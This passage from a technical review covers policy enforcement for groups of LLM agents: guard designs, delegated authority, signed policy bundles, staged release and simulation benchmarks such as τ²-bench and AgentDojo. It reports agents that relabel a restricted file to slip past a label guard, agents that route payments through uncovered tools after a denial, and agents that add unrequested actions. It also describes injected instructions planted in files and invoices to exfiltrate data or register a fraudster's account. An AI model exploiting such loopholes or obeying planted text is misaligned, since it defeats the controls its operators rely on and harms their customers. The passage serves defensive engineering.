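The February version of the paper reported that enforcement raised compliance on customer-service tasks from 48% to 93%. Palumbo and colleagues had picked six tasks, each to provoke a particular violation, and ran every task five times with each of three frontier models. The percentages are pass rates (43 and 84 of 90 runs), and a run could fail for reasons unrelated to policy, as all six failures under enforcement did. GPT-5.2 failed one returns task in three of five runs both with and without enforcement, and the engine blocked nothing in those runs.

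The newest version covers all 164 airline and retail tasks, with four runs for each of three models. These are its results, with those for the other two case studies:

| Case study | Measure | Policy in prompt only | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, airline | Task success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Customer service, retail | Task success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Planted instructions | Successful attacks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 under each of three policies |
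| Drug safety | Compliant runs | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The gains of 6.8 and 1.1 percentage points are a better guide to ordinary customer-service work than the jump from 48% to 93%. The prompts also changed. In February, the agents under enforcement had no written policy and learned the rules from denials, but in the newest version both groups have the policy. With enforcement and no written policy, GPT-5.2 completed two of five booking runs, compared with four of five when it had the policy and no enforcement.

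The rules also changed. A February rule blocked every cancellation that the customer blamed on an accidental booking, although the airline lets anyone cancel within 24 hours. The newest rules check the booking first. They also require confirmation before a change, but accept a "yes" anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, even one about a different reservation. For the same airline, Yu and colleagues required a new confirmation before every change, so a run could comply with the newest rules and still break theirs.

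Neither the customer-service tasks nor the planted-instruction test involves a group of agents. In the planted-instruction test, one agent reads a file containing an instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address. To check for false blocks, Palumbo and colleagues also had the agent email a report to a coworker, and it always succeeded. But the taint rule restricts only outside email, so this check couldn't measure how often the rule blocks legitimate messages to outsiders.

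The drug-safety workflow uses five agents to examine whether a type of drug causes or prevents a given outcome. One agent finds representative drugs and another reviews the selection. For each drug, a third agent delegates questions to a fourth, which fetches data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a fifth combines the findings. The policy requires the user to hold an authorised role and the fetching agent to register for approval before it contacts the FDA. In the February version's tests, the agents made 42 unauthorised requests over 15 runs without enforcement and none with it.

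This is good evidence that the monitor can impose an order of steps on a working group of agents. It's weaker evidence about data that passes between agents, because the rule only checks for an approval in the fetching agent's own conversation. Each delegation starts a new conversation, so the agent had to register again every time. The approval was also a formality, since the registration tool refused the first request and granted a later one, and the denial message told the agent to keep asking until it succeeded.

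### Labels that change along the way

A simpler design than a graph attaches a label to each file, and every agent's guard checks that label. Abdullah X tested what happens when an ordinary step changes the label. The experiment is part of POLIS, a set of five studies with 5,280 simulated episodes, 2,304 of them in the main study.

In each of these, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to finish a task. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or a better one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorised clean-up. Going straight to the Beta specialist always scores 10 points, getting approval first scores 9, and using the Alpha specialist scores from 10 down to 2 as the pressure increases. Under the greatest pressure, the planner can therefore gain one point by breaking the rule instead of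 asking for approval.

The main study ran all 96 combinations of four kinds of scenario, six business settings and four levels of pressure, with four models under six forms of governance. In one kind of scenario, translating or relabelling the file can change its visible label to "allowed", although Alpha's original restriction still applies. A *local guard* checks the visible label, while a *provenance guard* checks the original restriction and any later approval or authorised clean-up.

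| Governance | Violations | Completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 of 384 | 332 |
| Short prompt | 27 of 384 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 of 384 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt with the original permission | 7 of 384 | 359 |
| Local guard | 22 of 384 | 358 |
| Provenance guard | 0 of 384 | 367 |

All 22 violations under the local guard came from the 96 episodes in which a planner could change the label. In Abdullah X's example, the label blocked the better specialist, so the planner relabelled the file and sent it, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the violations and Mistral Small 4 for the rest; the other two models had none. A smaller test with three more models found violations in 25.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's episodes under the local guard, so the behaviour isn't limited to DeepSeek.

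The provenance guard's result of zero violations is less informative than it looks, because the guard and the scoring both use the original restriction, so the guard blocks everything the scorer would count as a violation. How the planners responded to blocks is more useful. The provenance guard blocked at least one forbidden attempt in 51 episodes, and the planner went on to finish the task legitimately in 44 of them. Under the local guard, 8 of the 32 episodes with a block still ended in a violation.

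Abdullah X acknowledges other limits. The loophole was a deliberate part of the design, so the 22 measures how often models used it, not how often real systems contain one. The detailed prompt told planners that relabelling doesn't remove a restriction, while the local guard's instructions told them which label it checked, so comparing 0 with 22 doesn't show that prompts are safer than guards. Only the planner is a working model in these episodes. The simulation marks the task as done once the planner chooses a capable specialist, so the results are about one agent's choice of route, not about agents influencing each other.

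The simulation also has an exact record of which file came from which. In a real company, an agent may read a restricted report and type its main figures into a new document. A provenance guard protects that document only if the system has recorded its link to the report. FORGE is designed to record such links by tracking what each agent has read.

### Authority that grows through delegation

Delegation can give an agent's request more authority than the agent has. Suppose a customer may spend 500, the orchestrator may spend 2,000, and the payments agent it delegates to may spend 10,000. If the bank's gateway checks only the spending limit of the agent that calls it, the customer can obtain a payment of 10,000 by sending the request through the orchestrator.

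A safer rule gives the request only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of actions open to each participant, the request's authority is:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

In this example, the chain has a limit of 500, and adding another agent can lower that limit but never raise it. To enforce this, the enforcement point needs its own record of the chain and can't rely on the payments agent to report who made the request. Abdullah X cites ChainCaps, a system that enforces a similar rule for chains of tools.

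The rule is too strict for some legitimate work. An orchestrator that can't read salary records might have good reason to ask a payroll agent for the company's total wage bill, but the rule would require the payroll agent to refuse. The company could make an explicit exception that lets the payroll agent release only totals. This follows the principle in POLIS that only a recognised event, such as an approval, should expand authority.

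Delegating a spending permission to several agents doesn't divide the budget among them. An orchestrator with 2,000 to spend could delegate to three workers and give each a limit of 2,000. No worker has more authority than the orchestrator, but together they can spend 6,000. To keep the total within 2,000, the workers have to reserve each payment against one shared counter.

### Policies that conflict

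Agents may also have rules that work separately but conflict when the agents work together. Suppose a support agent's policy requires it to tell customers why a payment failed, while a fraud agent's policy forbids anyone to reveal the result of a fraud check. When the fraud agent stops a payment, the support agent has to break one of the two policies.

FORGE combines all the rules in one engine and lets any denial override the other rules, which keeps the fraud result secret but leaves the obligation unmet. The owners of the two policies could instead agree on a neutral message to the customer, such as that the payment needs a manual review. A solver can find these conflicts before release only if it loads both policies together, and teams that release their agents separately may never do that.

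### Who may approve the group's work

Many policies allow an action once somebody has approved it. In a group of agents, the approver may have helped produce the proposal. If a rule checks only whether an approval exists, an agent that drafted an invoice could also approve its payment.

With a graph like FORGE's, an engineer can write a stricter rule that rejects an approval if the approver produced any event in the proposal's history. The rule should check the proposal's history rather than the final payment's, because the payment's history always includes the approval itself.

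This rule compares identities, but a company can easily run two copies of the same agent under different names. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that agents built on the same model may share its errors, so their agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad payment in ten. Two reviewers with unrelated errors would both miss about one in a hundred, but two copies that always make the same mistakes would still miss one in ten.

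Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from other operators and, where possible, other model families. He also recommends recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. He wants accountability to rest with identifiable people or organisations, because anyone can copy or replace an agent. A policy could apply this by checking the approving agent's operator as well as its name.

These proposals come from theories of human institutions, and Törnberg applies them mainly to scientific publishing. He thinks experiments should determine how they affect groups of AI agents. Some would be easy to try in a payments system. For example, to record judgements separately, the enforcement point only has to withhold each one until all have arrived.

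### Attestations between agents

Agents from different companies may not share an engine, graph or counter. Mavračić presents Policy Cards as a foundation for assurance among many agents and suggests that cards could later include cryptographic attestations. Such an attestation would be a signed statement, for example that an agent operates under version 1.2.0 of its card. Another company's agent could request one before sending a file.

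A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed that exact statement. If the statement includes a fingerprint of the card, the recipient can confirm which card it refers to and check that card with the validator. If the recipient also sends a new random number for the signer to sign, nobody can reuse an old statement.

The signed statement could still be false, because the engine might have loaded a different card. If the agent itself can use the signing key, a planted instruction might cause it to sign something false, so the enforcement point should hold the key instead. Some processors can attest which program a machine has started, which would be better evidence that a particular engine was running with a particular policy. But the recipient would still have to trust that every action went through that engine and, with Policy Cards, that the engine interpreted the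 card correctly.

Even a true attestation covers only the agent it describes. The Paris, Rome and Oslo agents could each attest truthfully that they had followed their own rules while 17,100 went to the fraudster. The bank's gateway would have better evidence if the service that keeps the shared counter signed a receipt confirming that it had reserved 1,900 for this payee. The gateway would have to refuse any payment without a receipt and accept each receipt only once. It would then rely on the counter service instead of the agents' own attestations.

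## Packaging, approving and releasing a policy with the software

A signed statement that an agent operates under version 1.2.0 of its policy does not identify the model, prompts or tools, which also shaped the agent's behaviour in its tests. If any of these changes afterwards, the test results apply to a different system from the one in service.

### What a test result applies to

Six parts have to stay fixed for a result to carry over from the tests to the release:

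| Part | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Model version | The agent proposes different actions or reacts differently to a denial |
| Prompts | A new instruction to retry after errors turns one refused payment into twenty attempts |
| Tool definitions | A renamed argument leaves a rule with nothing to read |
| Policy files | The engine applies different rules |
| Policy data | A limit of 2,000 becomes 20,000 |
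| Engine version | The same policy file loads on one server and fails on another |

A release manifest can record all six. For most of them it stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if anything in the file changes. A manifest for the payments agent might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "release": "payments-41",
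  "model": "example-model-2026-08-14",
  "prompts": "sha256:9f2c41...",
  "tool_definitions": "sha256:41ab07...",
  "policy_files": "sha256:c7d05e...",
  "policy_data": "sha256:0b93aa...",
  "policy_engine": "opa 1.9.0, sha256:e610d2...",
  "enforcement_point": "sha256:77f3b8...",
  "test_run": "simulation-2207"
}
```

The enforcement point has an entry in addition to the six because its code supplies facts such as `confidential_read`. The last line identifies the tests that this combination passed. Before the agent starts, the deployment software recomputes the hashes and stops if any differs.

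The model is the hardest part to identify exactly. A company that runs an open-weight model can hash the weights, but one that uses a provider's hosted model can record only its name. Some names always point to the newest version, so the manifest should give a dated one. Even then, the company has to trust the provider not to change the model behind that name.

Some policy data changes too often for the team to repeat a simulation after every update. Staff may add verified payees several times a day, for example. The team can instead set a fixed format for the list and test that the engine refuses any payee who isn't on it, whichever names it contains. A spending limit may sit in the same data file, but raising it changes what the agents may do as much as rewriting a rule would, so the team should rerun the tests for each new limit.

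### From files to a running bundle

Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documents how rules and data reach that engine:

1. *Build.* The command `opa build` packs the rules and data into a compressed archive. The engine loads only data files named `data.json` or `data.yaml` and ignores other JSON and YAML files. If an engineer saves a list of blocked accounts as `blocked.json`, the rule that reads the list will never fire.
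2. *Label.* A metadata file in the archive can give the bundle a revision, such as the identifier of a change in the Git version-control system. That identifies the rules, but not a payee list that the build copied from a database, so two bundles with the same revision could hold different lists.
3. *Sign.* The build adds a file that lists the bundle's other files with their hashes, and signs that list with a private key.
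4. *Distribute.* A server offers the archive for download. Styra's *OPA Control Plane Documentation* describes an open-source tool that keeps policies in Git, builds the bundles and pushes them to cloud storage. In Open Policy Agent's sample configuration, each engine looks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds.
5. *Verify.* The engine checks the signature with a public key that its operators installed separately. It then confirms that the signed list matches the files in the archive and recomputes each hash.
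6. *Activate.* If every check succeeds, the engine replaces its old rules and data and enforces the new ones immediately, without a restart.

When a fetch or a check fails, the outcome depends on what the engine already has:

| Situation | Rules in force |
|---|---|
| A running engine can't reach the server | The bundle already loaded |
| A new bundle fails verification | The bundle already loaded, and the engine reports the failure |
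| The engine restarts without the server but has a saved copy | The last bundle it activated and saved |
| The engine restarts with neither | None |
| An unsigned bundle arrives and nobody has configured verification | The new bundle, unchecked |

Saving a copy of the bundle to disk is optional. An engine with no bundle lacks the line `default allow := false`, because that line is part of the policy. The engine then returns "undefined", which the enforcement point has to treat as a refusal. The engine's health check can include the state of its bundles, so the deployment software can use the check to keep agents idle until the rules have loaded.

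Keeping the old bundle protects agents from a damaged update but not from a missing one. If the company has just taken a fraudster off the payee list, an engine that can't fetch the update will go on approving payments to him. The company can give each bundle an expiry date and write a rule that refuses payments after that date, but a long network failure would then stop legitimate payments too.

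Open Policy Agent also offers *delta bundles*, which contain only the edits, for data that changes often. Teams can't sign them, and the engine doesn't save them to disk. If staff remove a payee with a delta bundle and the engine then restarts from its saved copy, the payee is back on the list until the engine reaches the server. A delta bundle with an empty list of edits deletes all the engine's data, which disables a ban on blocked accounts just as a renamed argument does.

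### What a signature proves

A bundle's signature, like an attestation's, ties the bundle's exact contents to a key, so an attacker who breaks into the server and alters a rule can't produce a matching signature without that key.

The signature isn't evidence that the rules are right. A bank could sign the three payment rules from Mavračić's example card, which have gaps and overlaps, and the engine would still load them.

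A valid signature doesn't prove that the bundle is current. The signature can include the time of signing, but Open Policy Agent doesn't check it during verification, so an old bundle still passes. An attacker who controls the server could serve an old bundle to reopen a loophole that the company has closed. An expiry date inside the bundle limits how long an attacker can do this.

The commands that engineers use to evaluate and test policies don't verify signatures, so a pipeline could test one bundle and release another without either step reporting an error. Comparing the hash of the bundle that passed the tests with the hash of the one in service would reveal the difference.

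### Shipping the policy with the agents or separately

If the bundle ships in the same release as the agents, every server runs a combination of software and policy that has passed the tests, but the team must rebuild and redeploy the whole release to correct one mistaken rule. If the engines fetch bundles separately, the correction can reach them in about 20 seconds under the sample configuration. But any software version in service may then run with any policy version. Three software versions and four policy versions make twelve combinations, and the team may have tested only four of them.

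The policy engine can ship in the same release as the agent and remain a separate program, so the rules don't have to go in the agent's own code. Kaptein and colleagues object to putting them there because nobody can audit, update or enforce such checks independently of the agent, and an agent that can write code might bypass them.

A company can also keep updating policy and software separately but restrict which versions run together. Each policy bundle's metadata lists the software releases that the team has tested with it. A rule can read this list and refuse requests from any other release, provided that the enforcement point includes the release's identifier in each request.

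That rule would also delay an urgent repair, so the company may want an exception for changes that only remove permissions, such as a ban on a compromised account. A solver can confirm that the new policy permits nothing the old one refused. But the agents haven't been tested with the new policy, and one might keep retrying the banned payment, so the team should run that test as soon as the ban is in place.

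### When half the agents have the new version

Engines that fetch their own bundles don't all update at the same time, and running two versions of a policy together can be unsafe even if each is safe alone. For example, a company might have ten agents that draft payments from invoices and ten that send them. Under version 1 of the policy, the engine checks the account against the list of verified payees when an agent sends the money. Version 2 moves this check to the drafting stage so that staff hear about an unknown account sooner. During the update, a payment drafted under version 1 and sent under version 2 would miss the check.

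Both versions pass their tests, because each checks every payment once. Halfway through the update, five agents of each kind have version 2:

| Drafting agent | Sending agent | Checks on the account |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Version 1 | One, when the money goes out |
| Version 2 | Version 2 | One, at drafting |
| Version 2 | Version 1 | Two |
| Version 1 | Version 2 | None |

If payment drafts are assigned to sending agents at random, a quarter of all payments go unchecked. Every agent follows its own rules, and the decision log shows only permitted actions.

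When a share p of each group has version 2, the unchecked share of payments is p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p is one half. Starting with 5% of the agents lowers it to 4.75%. But those agents send 5% of the payments, so 95% of what they send is unchecked, and a small trial of version 2 would mostly test the unsafe combination.

The problem can still occur if every agent updates at the same instant. Under version 1, an agent may draft a payment on Monday evening without checking the account, leaving another agent to send it on Tuesday. If the update happens overnight, the second agent sends the payment under version 2, and neither agent checks the account.

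The company can avoid the gap with two smaller releases. The first adds the check at drafting and keeps the later check. The second removes the later check, once every drafting agent has the first release and all the older drafts have cleared. Every payment therefore goes through at least one check. Alternatively, the enforcement point can attach a record of the check to each draft, and version 2 can refuse to send any draft without that record.

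### Staged release

After the policy passes its simulation tests, a team can introduce it to real traffic in stages, beginning with log-only mode. If it replaces an older policy, the old one should keep blocking actions during the trial to protect the payments, while the engine records what the new one would have done.

Log-only mode is good at finding false blocks because it covers all the traffic. At 2,000 payments a day, a rule that would wrongly refuse one in 500 produces about four false blocks in the log each day. But the agents never receive a denial, so the log can't show how they would respond to one. The traffic may also include no attacks, in which case the log is no evidence that the rules would stop them.

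The next stage enforces the policy on a small share of the traffic, perhaps 5%, so that some agents do receive denials. This trial is a poor way to find rare errors. If it covers 100 payments a day, the same faulty rule has an 82% chance of causing no false block on the first day, and the team would have to wait about 15 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The share should consist of complete workflows, so that a payment doesn't pass between agents running different versions. Even then, a limited trial may not test rules about the whole group. The company with offices in Paris, Rome and Oslo might try its shared limit of 6,000 per payee per hour in Paris alone. The fraudster's three invoices to Paris total 5,700, which is under the limit, although the three offices together send 17,100.

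If the results are acceptable, the team can move to full enforcement. Before it does, it should decide what would make it return to the previous version. A rollback should restore the whole combination in the old manifest, because restoring only the policy may create an untested combination.

A rollback also reopens any loophole the new version closed, and it can't recall payments already sent. Shared data may need repair as well. If the new version started recording the counter in cents, the old one would read 1,900 euros as 190,000 and refuse every further payment to that payee.

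### Approval and exceptions

The person who writes a rule shouldn't be able to release it alone. One way to prevent this is to give only the build system access to the signing key and have it sign a bundle only after a second person has approved it. Open Policy Agent currently allows one signature per bundle, so the author and the approver can't both sign it, and the company has to record their approvals elsewhere.

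Besides the changed lines, the approver needs to see a solver's list of newly permitted requests and the denials from log-only mode, which show what the change would do. The approval should also record the hash of the finished bundle, since the build may have added data that the approver never saw in the source files.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that people who approve agents' individual actions may do so without real scrutiny when they have a lot of context to review and little time. Someone who has to review 300 changed rules on the afternoon of a release faces much the same problem. Smaller, more frequent releases would make the review easier.

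Changes to data also need a second person's approval, because anyone who can add a verified payee can authorise payments to that payee without changing a rule.

Exceptions like those in Policy Cards are easiest to control if they are also data with an end date. The company might let a supplier receive 9,000 for new equipment, above the usual hourly limit:

```rego
exception_applies if {
    some e in data.exceptions
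    e.rule == "hourly-payee-limit"
    e.payee == input.args.recipient
    input.args.amount <= e.max_amount
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}
```

The rule checks the end date at every decision, so the exception stops on time even if nobody deletes it or the engine can't fetch an update. If the date is missing, the exception never applies. But the rule doesn't limit the number of payments, so an agent could send 9,000 twice before the deadline. To prevent that, the service that keeps the shared counter also has to record that an agent has used the exception.

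### Changes that a model proposes

Language models can propose changes to a policy that is already in service. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an emulated network of connected devices. Both attacks and the defences against them can overload the central controller that manages the network's switches. At each switch, a reinforcement-learning agent decides how to treat suspicious traffic, for example by slowing, dropping or quarantining it. A shared policy determines which of these actions the agents may take and when, and sets the weights in the reward they learn from.

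At regular intervals, language models propose an edit to the policy, which then goes through these steps:

1. One model role diagnoses a problem, such as frequent quarantines that overload the controller, and another converts the diagnosis into a structured edit.
2. Ordinary code checks the edit's format. The models may change only certain settings, within fixed ranges, and can't alter what the switch agents have learned.
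3. Another model role writes stress tests, and the system runs the old and new policies under the same tests.
4. Code checks the new policy against hard safety limits. It also checks that attack detection, network delay and the controller's backlog haven't become worse by more than a set margin.
5. A final model role approves or rejects the edit.

If any check fails, the last validated policy stays in force. The system accepted 11 of 25 edits and rejected 14, seven of which violated a hard safety limit. Accepted edits raised the detection score by 0.006 on average, while rejected edits lowered it by 0.028. That difference is weak evidence that the checks work, because the system partly used the detection score to decide which edits to accept.

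Jamshidi and colleagues' algorithm deploys an edit only if it passes the coded checks and a final model approves it, although they call the deployment decisions deterministic. An erratic answer from that model can block an edit but can't admit one that failed the checks. The role that writes the stress tests has more influence. All the model roles use GPT-4o mini, so a danger that the model misses when it proposes an edit may also be missing from the tests. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the validation is empirical and doesn't guarantee safety under other conditions. The switch agents also keep learning after an edit takes effect, so the combination of policy and agents that passed the tests soon changes.

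Keeping the last validated policy is a sensible response to a bad edit, but it doesn't fix the problem that prompted the edit. If quarantines are overloading the controller, they will keep doing so after the system rejects the edit. The system should therefore alert someone when it rejects several edits meant to fix the same problem.

A payments company could use much the same procedure, with a person approving any edit that widens permissions. It would also have to control what the model that proposes edits can read. Jamshidi and colleagues give their models only summary statistics, partly to reduce the risk that someone manipulates them through the traffic. A model that reads full traces from payments agents would also read the fraudster's invoices, which could contain an instruction to add his account to the verified list.

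### Records as legal evidence

The same files can help a company show that it has met legal duties. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, part of the law firm's guide to the Act, says these logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release.

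These duties don't apply yet. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, gave August 2026 as the start date, but an amending regulation has since postponed it. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards appear. Its examples include recruitment and creditworthiness assessment under Annex III, and medical devices and lifts under Annex I. An agent that assesses people for loans would be high-risk, but one that only pays a company's bills probably wouldn't be.

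High-risk systems already in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Old manifests would be useful because they show exactly what changed and when. Comparing hashes can't settle whether a new policy is a significant design change, because that is a legal judgement.

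| Record | What it can help show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The system recorded the engine's decisions automatically | Whether any actions bypassed the engine |
| Release manifest | Which parts changed, and when | Whether the change was legally significant |
| Approval record | Two people approved the change | Whether they understood it |
| Test results | The tested combination passed | Whether the tests covered the important risks |

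All four are evidence that a process was followed. The European Commission's *Recital 71* describes records and technical documentation as containing the information needed to assess compliance, so someone must still make the assessment. Reproducing an old decision from the log and the old bundle shows only that the engine applied its rules correctly. A lender's log could be complete and accurate even if its agent unlawfully turned down applicants under a rule that two people had approved.

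The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has requested and published for that purpose. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. A lender preparing its logs for December 2027 therefore has no harmonised standard for record-keeping to follow yet.

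## Running agents against the policy in a simulated environment

The `test_run` entry in the release manifest refers to a simulation in which live agents do the company's work under the new policy, with invented customers and invented money. A solver can establish which requests the rules permit, but not which requests the agents will make or what they will do after a refusal. A simulation for the payments agent needs five parts:

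- simulated tools that keep state, so that `send_money` lowers a balance in a mock bank and the next balance check returns the lower figure;
- simulated people, usually language models with private instructions, who play the user and the supervisor who handles escalations;
- the other agents in the group, such as the invoice reader and the orchestrator;
- the release's own policy bundle, engine and enforcement point, with hashes that match the manifest;
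- a separate checker that examines the mock bank's ledger and the trace after each run.

The simulation needs to track state because a mock tool that returns "success" for every payment could never show that three offices had together sent 17,100 to one account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its office environment from an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive that ordinary code reads and changes. An earlier benchmark used a language model to generate the tools' replies. That takes less work, but a planted instruction could mislead that model as well as the agent.

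Simulated users need to be designed as carefully as the tools. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had to add patient details to the simulated user's instructions, because the policy requires the agent to obtain authorisation and the original tasks gave the user nothing to authorise with. This is the retitled paper whose 88-rule medical policy Mondl and colleagues used. If a simulated user agreed to everything, a confirmation rule would never stop a mistake. The instructions should state what the user wants, what they know, and what they would refuse.

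### A checker that doesn't share the policy's mistakes

If the rule on payments to one payee counts only payments in euros, a fraudster can evade it by asking for Swiss francs, and a checker that reuses the rule will miss the violation too. The person who wrote the scenario knows which account belongs to the fraudster, so the checker can instead test whether that account received money. For the group limit, it can convert the ledger's entries to one currency, total them by payee and hour, and look for an approval. Reading the ledger instead of the decision log also lets the checker find payments that bypassed the enforcement point.

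Some violations don't show up in the final state. An agent that changes a booking without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first, so the checker also needs the trace for clauses about order or consent.

Separate scoring rules can still repeat a compiled rule's mistake, as Yu and colleagues' did with basic-economy tickets. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the policy files writes the checker from the original policy, then tests it on traces with known violations. It also helps to replay recorded calls in fresh copies of the environment. *CT0* (2026), which compares guards for agents, did this for all its recorded calls and got the same outcome each time, which is evidence that state left over from earlier runs hadn't affected the scores.

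Debenedetti and colleagues judge attacks with ordinary code that compares the environment before and after each run. They don't use a language model as the judge because an instruction strong enough to take over the agent might also take over a model that reads the agent's trace.

### After a denial

Suppose a recorded trace contains a payment of 900 euros to an account number taken from an invoice. The bank accepted the payment, and the agent then marked the invoice as paid and emailed the supplier. A new policy would deny the payment. In a replay, the policy engine denies it but still evaluates the next two calls, which a sensible agent would not have made after the denial.

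A replay is therefore exact only up to the first decision that differs from the recorded one. Until then, it is cheap and repeatable, and it can use real traffic. Later decisions apply to a sequence of events that the new policy would have interrupted. In a closed-loop run, the agent receives the denial and continues from there:

| What the live agent does | Final state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user, who verifies the account and adds it to the list, then pays | Supplier paid | Task completed after a correct denial |
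| Reports that it can't pay and stops | Invoice unpaid | No violation, task failed |
| Pays the supplier's older account, which is on the list | Money in the older account | Depends on whether the supplier still uses it |
| Sends the amount through a refund tool that the rule doesn't cover | Money in the unverified account | Violation, although the engine permitted the refund |

The replay looks identical in all four cases. It would record one denial, but not the completed task in the first row or the violation in the last.

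Engineers can save money by combining trace replay with live runs. They replay a trace up to the first changed decision, restore the tools to their state at that moment, and let a live agent take over. They should run each continuation several times because the same agent may ask the user in one run and try the refund tool in the next.

A company will usually have to write its own scenarios, because few public benchmarks include a policy that a checker could apply. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety instructions and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven stated requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions.

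### τ²-bench and repeated success

τ²-bench is one of the few that do. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, give the agent a written policy, a set of tools and a simulated customer, and set it 50 airline, 115 retail or 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer has tools too. The agent might ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the customer then does so on a mock phone with its own stored state.

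Three groups of functions define each telecom task. One creates the problem, for example by switching airplane mode on. Another gives the tool calls that solve it, and the last checks the final state, such as whether the phone has service. A program confirms that the listed solution works and that every part of it is necessary. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks by combining small problems, then selected 114. A payments team could build scenarios the same way from unknown payees, altered invoices and exhausted limits.

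The airline and retail tasks instead compare the final database with the expected one and, where relevant, check what the agent told the customer. Comparing the whole database is safer for testing a policy, because a check that the phone has service could pass an agent that restored the service but also changed the customer's contract. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes models that carry out the expected actions and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

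A run can also fail because of the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample. They found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom. The errors made the task impossible to complete in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. They attribute the lower telecom rate to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. The tasks have also contained errors, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes corrections to incorrect expected actions.

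An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. The benchmark therefore reports pass^k, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) defines as counting a task only if the agent completes it in all k independent runs. If an agent completes a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and pass^k is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent completes one task in all four runs and another in two of four. Its pass^1, the ordinary success rate, is 75%. Its pass^2 is 58%, because only one of the six possible pairs of runs on the second task contains two successes. Its pass^4 is 50%.

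The older tasks are now easy for the best models. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks in June 2025, while Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, now lists a top score of 99.1%. The newer banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents, and the best model tested completed about 25.5% of tasks. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, and Artificial Analysis lists 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max.

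If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of completing each banking task, its pass^4 would be about 2%. The actual figure of 20.6% means that it completes some tasks dependably and fails others nearly every time. A company could at first restrict the agent to the kinds of tasks it completes dependably.

Easy tasks are still useful for testing a policy. If agents complete 99% of tasks without the policy engine and 90% with it, the policy probably caused the drop. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* similarly uses the airline tasks to compare companies that host the same model.

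Task success doesn't measure compliance. An agent can skip a required confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state, so a policy test also needs a version of pass^k that counts a task as passed only if all k runs are free of violations. An agent that breaks a rule in one of every four runs of each task has 75% clean runs but scores zero on this measure for k = 4.

### AgentDojo and attacks that no longer work

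AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads, has 97 user tasks in four environments (an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and pairs each with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four environments together give 629. The benchmark reports three scores:

- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
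- *utility under attack*, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects;
- *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Tests need to measure how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, and how many it completes under attack. When *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested the model Fable 5 on 20 banking cases without a defence, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed every task when there was no attack. But it completed none of the users' tasks in the attacked runs, so an attacker who only wanted to stop a company's payments would have succeeded every time.

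Attack success without a defence now varies widely between models. *Kairos* (2026) reports 47.0% for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In *GRAD* (2026), one of 70 attacks succeeded against DeepSeek Flash. *GRAD* confirmed that the planted text reached the agent in every run, so the attacks didn't fail merely because the agent never saw it. The paper also notes that the 70 attacks covered only 35 tasks, so they weren't 70 independent tests.

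If almost no attacks succeed without the policy engine, seeing none succeed with it is little evidence that the rules work. Engineers can then test with stronger attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks for the system under test. When DeepSeek-v4-Pro ran with a filter called PIGuard, none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, but 8.2% of the generated ones did.

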